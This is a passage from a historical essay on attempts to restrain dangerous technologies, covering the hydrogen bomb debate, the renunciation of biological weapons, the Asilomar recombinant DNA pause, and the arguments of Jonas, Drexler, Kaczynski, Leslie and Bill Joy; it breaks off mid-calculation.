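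Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought it highly probable that instruments outside a country could detect a test there, so the pledge could work without inspectors. If another country broke it, the United States could reconsider.

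President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He and his advisers gave great weight to the possibility that the Soviet Union would build one. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapons, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts against the majority's hope that an example would be enough, but less strongly against the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which allowed for Soviet cheating. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely, because its large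 lead in atomic bombs would have given it time to respond to a Soviet test. Truman never offered the pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have held.

### Renouncing war, or living with progress

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had warned of such a weapon in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, before most politicians had heard of it. He said that an atomic bomb might one day trigger a much more powerful explosion, in which hydrogen would turn into helium. He asked whether a scientific society could survive or must destroy itself, and answered that people had to abolish war. He saw international control of atomic weapons as a step towards this. Over the next few years he suggested more than once that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept such control, even at the risk of war.

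By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested fusion weapons, and Russell addressed both equally. He released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July, signed by eleven scientists and intellectuals. Albert Einstein had signed it days before he died. Rotblat also signed, as did Joliot, who had refused Szilard's pact in 1939.

The signatories did not think a ban on hydrogen bombs would be enough. If war broke out, they argued, both sides would start making the bombs again, because a side that made them would defeat one that did not. They thought an agreement to give up the bombs could still reduce tension and the fear of sudden attack, but that the only lasting remedy was to renounce war. The risk of rearmament is a serious difficulty for relinquishment, since a country that destroys its weapons still knows how to make them. But renouncing war is a much larger task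 than banning a weapon, and the manifesto contains no detailed plan for it.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and was by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, published *Can We Survive Technology?* in *Fortune* in June 1955, a month before the manifesto. He too thought the danger was growing, because technologies now acted on a scale comparable with the earth itself and people could no longer escape the effects by moving elsewhere. He expected deliberate climate control, for instance, to entangle countries' affairs even more thoroughly than nuclear weapons did. But he thought that prohibiting technologies would not work.

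Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to be separated for long. Military secrecy can keep some research apart from the rest for perhaps five years, which can be enough in an arms race, but a ban would have to last. Countries would also be tempted to cheat because the techniques are so close, so an authority would have to enforce the ban everywhere. An authority strong and trusted enough to do this could exist only if countries had already settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. He gave most weight to the cultural objection that forbidding invention goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and put his hope in patience, flexibility and everyday good judgement.

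His point about enforcement describes the failure of 1946 well, because the Authority needed the trust that it was supposed to create. He was too sweeping about the difficulty of separating dangerous activities from safe ones. The State Department's consultants had found a workable line between them by starting from a scarce material, and had expected to redraw it as knowledge changed. A temporary delay can also be worth having, as the wartime silence about carbon suggests. His reliance on good judgement assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them, which the hydrogen bomb had made less certain.

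The signatories of the manifesto had called for a conference of scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and Rotblat became secretary-general of the resulting organisation. The Pugwash conferences could not forbid anything, but they let scientists from rival countries discuss arms control in private when their governments had few such channels. Some participants advised their governments after returning home.

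## Biological weapons and recombinant DNA: two cases of restraint, 1969–1993

### A weapon the generals could spare

By the late 1960s the US Army had been developing biological weapons for twenty-five years. *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a stockpile that contained the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins. The Army had loaded bomblets and spray tanks with these agents and kept them in refrigerated bunkers. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, lethal or not, without waiting for any other country to do the same.

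The staff of the National Security Council had summarised the case for him that October in a paper that has since been declassified. They described germ weapons as cheap and highly toxic but hard to control, since nobody could predict how many people an attack would infect or confine the disease to the target area. The victims might never learn who had attacked them, and retaliating with germs would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out nuclear war, germ weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research.

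Oppenheimer's committee had argued much the same about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman feared a Soviet lead. Twenty years later, few officials thought a Soviet lead in germ weapons would matter much.

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and he promised only not to use them first. Nerve gas acts quickly enough to be useful on a battlefield, and officials thought the threat of retaliation deterred Soviet use. In the early 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a unilateral halt to chemical weapons production. They argued that a halt would immediately restrict the United States and no one else, and would probably become permanent even without an agreement.

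### Meselson and the cheap weapon

The biologist Matthew Meselson gave the government another reason to stop. As he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he was a summer consultant to the US arms control agency in 1963 when a colonel showed him round Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. The colonel pointed out a building for growing anthrax and said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to make it, because the United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from showing the world a cheaper way to kill on the same scale.

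Meselson wrote papers on the subject for his friend Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger later told him that it had made a big impression on Nixon.

Meselson told John Rezek of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in an interview that the main memorandum prepared for Nixon gave two reasons for giving up germ weapons: the United States had more reliable weapons, and an American programme would undermine efforts to stop others from acquiring them. The October summary supports the first much more clearly. It describes the agents as inexpensive and within reach of virtually any industrial nation, but does not present this as a reason to give them up. Nixon had political motives too. The declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's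 Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) show an administration worried about public criticism, which the Vietnam War had sharpened. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it.

Toxins, which are poisons that living things make, raised a further problem because chemists could also make some of them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to class toxins as chemical weapons and so keep them. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, with a letter urging him to group toxins with biological weapons. Kissinger favoured a compromise that would have banned toxins extracted from organisms but allowed synthetic ones. Nixon renounced both kinds that February. By Meselson's account, Kissinger told him that the only part of the paper that had mattered to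 Nixon was a passage about the president's credibility. It borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons works best for a rich country with a nuclear arsenal. A poorer country might want biological weapons because they are cheap, which is why the United States did not want them to spread. Meselson told Rezek that no state had adopted them as a substitute for other strategic weapons, but Iraq came close. It had no nuclear weapons, and before the Gulf War of 1991 it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

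### What Nixon kept

Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined American work to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures. It also permitted research into the offensive uses of germs where this was needed to work out what defences the country required. Such research can look much like weapons development to an outsider. By the end of 1973, the armed forces had destroyed the agents at their bases, apart from some that Fort Detrick kept for defensive research.

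The Central Intelligence Agency did not fully comply with the president's direct order. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the agency had secretly kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. According to Wampler, the collection could have sickened or killed millions of people.

Nixon also could not take back what American scientists had already published. Meselson told Rezek that, soon after the Second World War, the government let scientists from the weapons programme publish detailed papers on choosing agents, preparing them and spreading them through the air. Yet terrorists and criminals had rarely used germs since then, and only on a small scale. This is some evidence that published knowledge does not lead straight to mass killing, though it covers only the methods and people of those decades. Meselson thinks the hardest step is deciding to have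 such weapons at all, so he prefers to say little about them in public, in case a warning gives somebody the idea.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims when he announced his decision. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but allows them to keep germs and toxins for peaceful and protective purposes. No inspectors check whether they comply. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

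The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to use the new genetic techniques to make microbes more resistant to treatment.

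The Soviet programme came to light slowly. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992, because most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued in breach of the convention, and ordered it to stop. Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had ended.

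Wampler suggests that Soviet suspicion of the United States was an important motive. The Americans had continued secret defensive research, and the CIA's hidden stocks seemed to confirm that they had never really given up biological weapons. But Biopreparat already existed when the Senate revealed those stocks in 1975, so the revelations cannot explain why the programme began, though they may have helped Soviet officials to justify it.

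The majority on Oppenheimer's committee had relied on the hope that others would follow a good example, and the violation weakens that hope. It weakens the case for Nixon's decision much less, because his advisers had not counted on Soviet restraint. They thought the United States could do without germ weapons whatever Moscow did. Joy, however, wanted people to give up technologies that they had much stronger reasons to keep than the United States had for keeping germ weapons.

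Meselson still thinks a treaty without inspections is worth having. A former Soviet negotiator told him that when officials meet to discuss a forbidden weapon, the treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry ask what will happen if other countries find out. The argument is reasonable, but if anyone in Moscow asked that question in the 1970s, it did not stop Biopreparat.

### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

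By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, requires its members to declare their stocks, destroy them under supervision and let international inspectors into chemical plants. It came into force in 1997, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Inspections have not prevented every violation. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators concluded that its air force later dropped sarin and chlorine.

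Industry accounts for part of the difference between the treaties. Meselson recalls that American chemical companies supported the chemical weapons convention to improve their public image and to make sure the rules did them no serious harm. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help work out what inspectors could sample and see. When diplomats later tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, the drug manufacturers' association opposed them. Meselson doubts that it had asked its members. The head of Merck told him his company would welcome visits to its factories, since its real secrets were in its research laboratories. By then the United States had pulled out of the talks. It rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it doubted whether anyone could verify compliance and that inspections might expose defensive research and confidential business information.

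Biology would have made inspection hard even with willing companies, though Meselson's story makes the failure sound like a misunderstanding. Attacking a large area takes far less of a germ than of a nerve agent, and germs multiply. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for tons of material and the plant to make it, but a few vials and an ordinary fermenter are much easier to hide or explain away. A research laboratory is a good place to hide them, and Merck would not have opened its laboratories.

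### Seven months without certain experiments

While the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, a group of biologists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop some of their work. Biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another, and to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if such bacteria escaped and infected people.

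In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The request was for a temporary moratorium, to last until people had tried to assess the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method and had the most to gain from using it. They had no power to enforce the request, but biologists generally complied.

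About 140 people, mostly biologists, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the halt. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while high-risk ones needed sealed rooms and filtered air. They also wanted biological containment, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

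This was close to the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo later recommended. Using weakened bacteria also partly solved the problem that replicators pose for such a cap, because scientists could learn from small experiments with organisms that were unlikely to spread if they escaped.

The US National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. They applied only to scientists who took federal money, although many companies followed them voluntarily. The agency began relaxing them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or allowed them under ordinary precautions. By then researchers had gained experience with the weakened bacteria. One team had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was much less infectious in that form than the virus itself.

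No known epidemic has come from this research. The precautions may be the reason, but the later experiments suggest that most of the work had been fairly safe all along. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it as an overreaction. Since nobody knew the risk in 1974, delaying some experiments for seven months still seems a small sacrifice for finding out more.

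### What Asilomar left off the agenda

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to its narrow scope, rather than its rules. The organisers set aside biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings, and concentrated on whether modified organisms might escape from a laboratory. Biologists could answer that question themselves, and focusing on it left them largely in control of a decision that also affected other people. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After several months of study, a panel of residents recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter rules.

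The critics are right that the narrow agenda left out the more dangerous use of the technique. Soviet biologists came to Asilomar to discuss preventing accidents while laboratories in their country were starting to alter germs for use as weapons. A longer discussion in California would hardly have stopped Biopreparat, but the success of the safety rules does not show whether scientists can restrain a government that wants weapons. When some 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence and engineered organisms meant for use outside the laboratory.

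The timing also made the pause easier. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), Berg and his fellow organisers noted that the technique had no practical application yet, though they expected that to change. Only a small number of laboratories could use it, and many of their leaders knew one another. Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria went on sale in the early 1980s. By then, anyone calling for a voluntary halt would have had to persuade investors, competing companies and patients as well as a few dozen professors. Nixon's decision was easier because his generals had little use for the weapons he gave up and no company depended on selling them.

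## Replicating machines, duties to the future and revolt against industry, 1979–1999

Nixon's advisers and the biologists at Asilomar each judged a particular technique. In the two decades after Asilomar, several writers looked for broader reasons to fear new technology. Bill Joy drew on three of them in 2000: the engineer Eric Drexler, the philosopher John Leslie and the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. He did not mention Hans Jonas, who had come closest to stating a principle that would justify relinquishment.

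### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Jonas, a German-born philosopher at the New School in New York, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Berdinesen (2023), in a work of the same title, summarises his starting point as the claim that the promises of modern technology had turned into a threat. Jonas had already argued in *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay from the early 1970s, that all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people's actions had a narrow range, so moralists could judge an action by its effects on people nearby. Now people could damage the whole living world and perhaps end human life.

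Jonas therefore proposed a new duty, to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He specified "genuine" because humanity might survive but engineer or condition its descendants into something less than human. He based the duty on nature rather than on the rights of future individuals, because he held that people who do not exist have no rights. Living things have purposes, and he argued that having purposes is itself good and that only human beings can take responsibility for this good. Many philosophers doubt that facts about nature can establish what people ought to do, but a reader can reject that step and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

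Jonas's practical rule was that when forecasts conflict and humanity is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* bases this rule on people's ability to foresee a possible catastrophe better than they can be sure of long-term benefits. Jonas also argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes, whereas engineers make large changes quickly. He added that people are freer to refuse the first step in a technology than the later ones, when they have come to depend on it. Finally, he held that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, even though a person may gamble with his own property or even his own life.

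Distant dangers rarely frighten people, so Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine such dangers and let themselves be moved. Ferguson's *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) argues that he meant more than that fear would be fitting, useful or virtuous. Jonas also defended alarmists against later ridicule. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, as quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. This is fair, but it makes warnings hard to assess afterwards. If no disaster follows, both sides can claim this proves them right, as with the recombinant DNA pause.

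The most serious objection to the rule is that it also forbids technologies that prevent disasters. Suppose that humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction from some natural cause, and that engineers could remove this risk with a device that has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People who apply Jonas's rule only to the device will refuse it and leave humanity with ten times the risk. But refusing the device could also end in extinction, so applying the rule to both choices does not settle which one to take. People would have to compare the probabilities, and Jonas had proposed the rule because he thought they could seldom do this reliably.

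He had a partial answer. He allowed people to stake everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good, and he thought that most technological ventures aim only at improvement. The device would pass this test, but so would many other projects, because almost anyone can describe a project as protection. Truman's advisers defended the hydrogen bomb as protection against a Soviet one. The rule is most useful when a technology promises only comfort or profit and its worst outcome is both credible and total, and much less useful when each side can point to a catastrophe.

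Jonas also worried that voters would not accept the sacrifices that caution required, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian for this. On a more sympathetic reading, he raised the prospect to frighten people into changing course while they still had a choice.

### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler feared both a catastrophe from nanotechnology and the consequences if responsible people gave it up. The book describes an "assembler", a machine the size of a large molecule that would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them in a programmed order. The ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions, suggested to him that such a machine could work. An assembler would handle a far wider range of materials, so it could build almost any stable structure,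 including another assembler. A long dispute later arose over whether such machines are possible.

Drexler's calculation of how fast they might multiply appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. He supposed that an assembler and its equipment contained a billion atoms, which he considered a generous allowance, and that it could place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But every copy would also make copies, so the number would double every thousand seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, which gives

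2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion replicators

If the atoms were all carbon, these 68.7 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. They would pass a ton after 66 doublings, or just over eighteen hours, and would outweigh the Earth after 138, or less than 39 hours. Drexler knew that this growth could not happen in a bottle, because the replicators would run out of chemicals. The figures matter more because they imply that people would have little warning. People might overlook a milligram of dust at ten hours, and eight hours later they would have a ton.

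Drexler warned that replicators in the form of tough artificial "bacteria", able to eat almost anything, might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem, although *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends the more exact term "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole living environment. Drexler pointed out that destroying the world with nuclear weapons would take rare isotopes and a lot of equipment, while one speck of replicators made from common elements might be enough.

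Even so, Drexler opposed suppressing the technology. He argued that if one scientist refused to work on it, another would, and that a country that banned it would hand the lead to its rivals, perhaps including the most dangerous ones. A worldwide treaty could in principle avoid both problems, but he did not think anyone could verify it. Chemists, biologists and computer designers were all moving towards assemblers for ordinary medical and commercial reasons, often in small laboratories, and inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium mine to monitor.

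He wanted cautious countries to develop the technology first and use their lead to build defences. In the meantime, researchers could work inside tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. The main defence would be an "active shield" of microscopic machines, spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack microbes. He expected defenders to have an advantage because they could design and position their machines beforehand.

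Others who took nanotechnology just as seriously disagreed about active shields. On a mailing list in January 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later campaigned against building superintelligent AI, called them "a pipe dream". He granted that shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but thought that replicators designed as weapons, or "red goo", would always defeat the shields. Sandberg (1999) answered in *Re: Major Technologies* that effective red goo and effective immune systems both looked hard to build. A year later, Joy objected that a shield might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect.

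Drexler's argument against a ban is stronger than his argument for the shield. A treaty nobody can verify may disarm only the countries that honour it, but his alternative requires a good deal of luck. The cautious countries must win the race, finish a shield before anyone else builds a replicator, and make it work without a full-scale trial. The United States' lead in atomic bombs gave it neither a defence against them nor an agreement to control them.

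Drexler later worried less about accidents. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safe manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as an answer to "overactive" fears of gray goo.

### Kaczynski's case against reform

Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, murdered three people, Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray, and injured 23 others with homemade bombs. He offered to stop if a major publication printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the *Washington Post* did so in September 1995. He had hoped that violence would make people take his ideas seriously, but the murders are not evidence for or against those ideas.

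Much of the manifesto concerns freedom. Kaczynski thought people need to pursue serious goals by their own efforts, and that industrial society prevents this by making them fit the requirements of large organisations. He borrowed a good deal from the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, whose 1954 book *The Technological Society* described technology as a system developing beyond anyone's control.

He denied that people could reform this system piece by piece, keeping the good parts and discarding the bad. Modern medicine, for instance, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and those depend on an advanced economy. He also thought people lose their freedom through a series of improvements that each look harmless. The first motorists gained a new way to travel and took nothing from anyone who preferred to walk. Then cities spread out to suit the car, until many people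 could not get to work without one. Laws might slow such changes, but he expected the laws to wear away, since a restriction may end the first time its defenders lose.

The Kaczynski passage that Ray Kurzweil reprinted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and that Joy later quoted, begins by supposing that engineers have built machines that do everything better than people. If people let the machines make all their own decisions, nobody could predict the results. Kaczynski thought people would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running became too complicated for anyone to understand. By then, he wrote, "turning them off would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or the machines to seize it. If people kept control instead, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need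 anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else, let them die out, or keep them comfortable and purposeless, like domestic animals.

Samuel Butler's Erewhonian author had made much the same point about dependence, but Kaczynski set out the steps more precisely, and none of them requires anyone to act foolishly. The weakest is the step from dependence to helplessness. People already depend on electricity grids that they cannot simply switch off, yet they can replace power stations, change the rules and break up the companies that run the grids. They would lose this kind of control only if nobody could judge whether a proposed change was an improvement. That could happen with machines far more capable than their owners, so the argument is strongest under the passage's opening assumption.

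His general claim that reform must fail is harder to defend. Nixon gave up germ weapons without giving up vaccines, and biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA in response to evidence, rather than simply letting them erode. Both were easy cases, but they show that people can sometimes separate one use of a science from the rest.

Kaczynski's remedy was a revolution to bring down industrial society. He thought it had to be worldwide, because a country that gave up its factories alone would be at the mercy of those that kept theirs. He also answered the objection that knowledge would survive. Villagers can maintain a simple tool, but a refrigerator needs specialised parts and a power supply, so he expected such technologies to disappear for a long time once the industrial base had gone. This argument would be weaker for a replicator, which might need no factory after someone had made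 the first replicator.

Kaczynski conceded that the collapse of industrial society would be terrible but argued that a later collapse would be worse. Because billions of people depended on industrial farming and medicine, his proposal would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe in order to prevent one that might never have happened. Joy saw some merit in Kaczynski's passage on machines, but he called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane and proposed nothing like his revolution.

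### Leslie's 30 per cent

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, surveyed the dangers to human survival one by one, including nuclear war, engineered disease, pollution, asteroids, nanotechnology, intelligent computers and accidents in high-energy physics. He put the chance that humanity would die out within the next five centuries at about 30 per cent. He reached this figure by weighing the evidence, without a formula for combining the separate risks.

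Joy cited the figure as "at least 30 percent" without mentioning that it covered five centuries. If the risk were the same every year, 30 per cent over five hundred years would come to about 7 per cent a century, or 0.07 per cent a year. The risk might well be concentrated in the near future, but that cannot be inferred from the total alone.

Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. It asks people to treat themselves as if someone had picked them at random from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that humanity will produce either N₁ people in all, if it ends soon, or a larger number, N₂, if it lasts. The chance of having any particular place in the sequence of births is 1/N₁ in the short history and 1/N₂ in the long one, provided that the place occurs in both. If p is the probability of the short history before anyone considers this,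 the revised probability is

(p/N₁) / [p/N₁ + (1 − p)/N₂]

If the short history contains 200 billion people, the long one contains ten times as many, and the short history starts with a probability of 30 per cent, its revised probability is about 81 per cent. If the long history contains a thousand times as many people as the short one, the revised probability is 99.8 per cent.

Joy reports in a note that Leslie thought anyone who accepted Carter's argument should put the risk of extinction substantially higher. But Leslie did not think the argument could produce an estimate by itself, because someone has to supply p by studying the actual dangers. He also accepted that the argument is weaker if chance events or free decisions could still change the length of human history, since there would then be no fixed total of people from which to imagine a random pick.

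Some other critics deny that people should reason as though they were picked at random, while others point out that a longer history also gives each of us more chances to exist. If we multiply the probability of each history by the number of people in it, N₁ and N₂ cancel and the answer returns to 30 per cent. But anyone who reasons this way must also favour theories of the universe merely because they imply enormous populations.

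The doomsday argument, even if accepted, does not show which technologies to give up. It raises the estimated probability of early human extinction from any cause, including an asteroid or a natural disease that a technology people had given up might have stopped.

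## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment, 2000

Bill Joy helped build the modern computer industry before he called for limits on research. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he developed a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded Sun Microsystems in 1982 and worked there on microprocessors and the Java programming language. He spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and admitted that they were still far from reliable. Drawing on this experience, he wrote in his essay that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

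In the autumn of 1998, Joy was in a hotel bar at a technology conference with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil expected technology to advance faster and faster until people became robots or merged with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear an inventor he respected describe them as a near-term prospect. Even if Searle is right, his objection is not very reassuring, because a machine doesn't have to be conscious to replace people or copy itself.

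Kurzweil gave Joy part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he found Kaczynski's passage about dependence on machines. Joy found a similar argument in *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until nobody could afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

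Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But Kaczynski had described just such a gradual loss of control.

Joy tried out his ideas in a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999, later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies, and he called for a discussion of what people wanted to become. He did not propose giving anything up until his *Wired* essay of April 2000.

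### From self-copying to mass destruction

Joy wanted to limit genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. He feared them mainly because their products might copy themselves. He had seen something similar in computer networks, where messages can multiply out of control, but at worst they disable some machines or bring down the network. An organism or a robot that multiplied this way could do physical damage.

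Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large operations. Joy expected GNR to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, and he coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass killing that takes only know-how. Later in 2000, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told Casey Walker that he expected the barrier to entry to fall and finally disappear as more of the work became computational. Biologists hoped to design organisms on computers rather than by laboratory experiment, and nanotechnology and robotics already depended heavily on computing.

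Joy argued that commerce would spread knowledge of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Governments had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons in their own laboratories, where they could keep results secret for a time. Companies were developing these newer technologies for sale, under pressure from competitors, and Joy pointed out that nobody profits from publicising the dangers. He concluded that individuals and small groups would soon be able to do harm on a scale that only states had managed before.

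Joy thought people could cause a disaster without intending to. He told Walker that he worried more about a normal business venture with a disastrous result nobody had foreseen than about a James Bond villain. He contrasted this with environmental damage, which builds up from the reasonable behaviour of very many people, whereas one person's reasonable behaviour might be enough to cause a disaster with a replicator.

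Joy also argued that people should act before the technologies existed. Complicated systems produce surprises, as when the overuse of antibiotics led to resistant bacteria. There might also be little warning. The last step to the atomic bomb was large and difficult, but the last step to a self-copying machine might be small, and it might come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal. To show how high the stakes were, he cited Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction and Kurzweil's remark that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which Kurzweil qualified by adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

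This reasoning applies best to genetics. A virus copies itself, a small laboratory can work on one, and medicine gives companies good reasons to improve the tools. It applies less well to robotics, because a robot that builds another robot needs more than knowledge. It needs metal, motors and computer chips, which today come from mines and very large factories. Moravec's prediction is a different kind of danger, because people could lose out to robots in the market without anyone attacking them or making a mistake. Joy was making two arguments, one about misuse and accidents and the other about replacement, and he offered the same remedy for both. But inspections meant to find terrorists and careless laboratories would not stop a profitable company from replacing its workers with robots.

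### Why he rejected escape and shields

Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. One was to leave the Earth, using spacecraft that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. If Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of change, people might have to leave by the middle of the century. Joy asked who would take responsibility for most of humanity, who would be left behind. He also suspected that the emigrants would take their problems with them, and the plan would require them to take at least one, self-copying machines.

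The other alternative was to build defences, or shields, against each technology, but Joy doubted that they would work. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke's observation that even a very expensive missile defence would let a few per cent of the missiles through, and argued that Drexler's active shield might attack the living world, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also said that nobody could build shields against robotics and genetics in time, and that developing such shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat itself.

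He gave a fuller reason to Walker, which was that a defence has to be perfect. An attacker needs only one virus that works, whereas a defender has to stop every virus, including those that nobody has seen before. A little arithmetic shows why this is worrying. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that it stops a hundred in a row is

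0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

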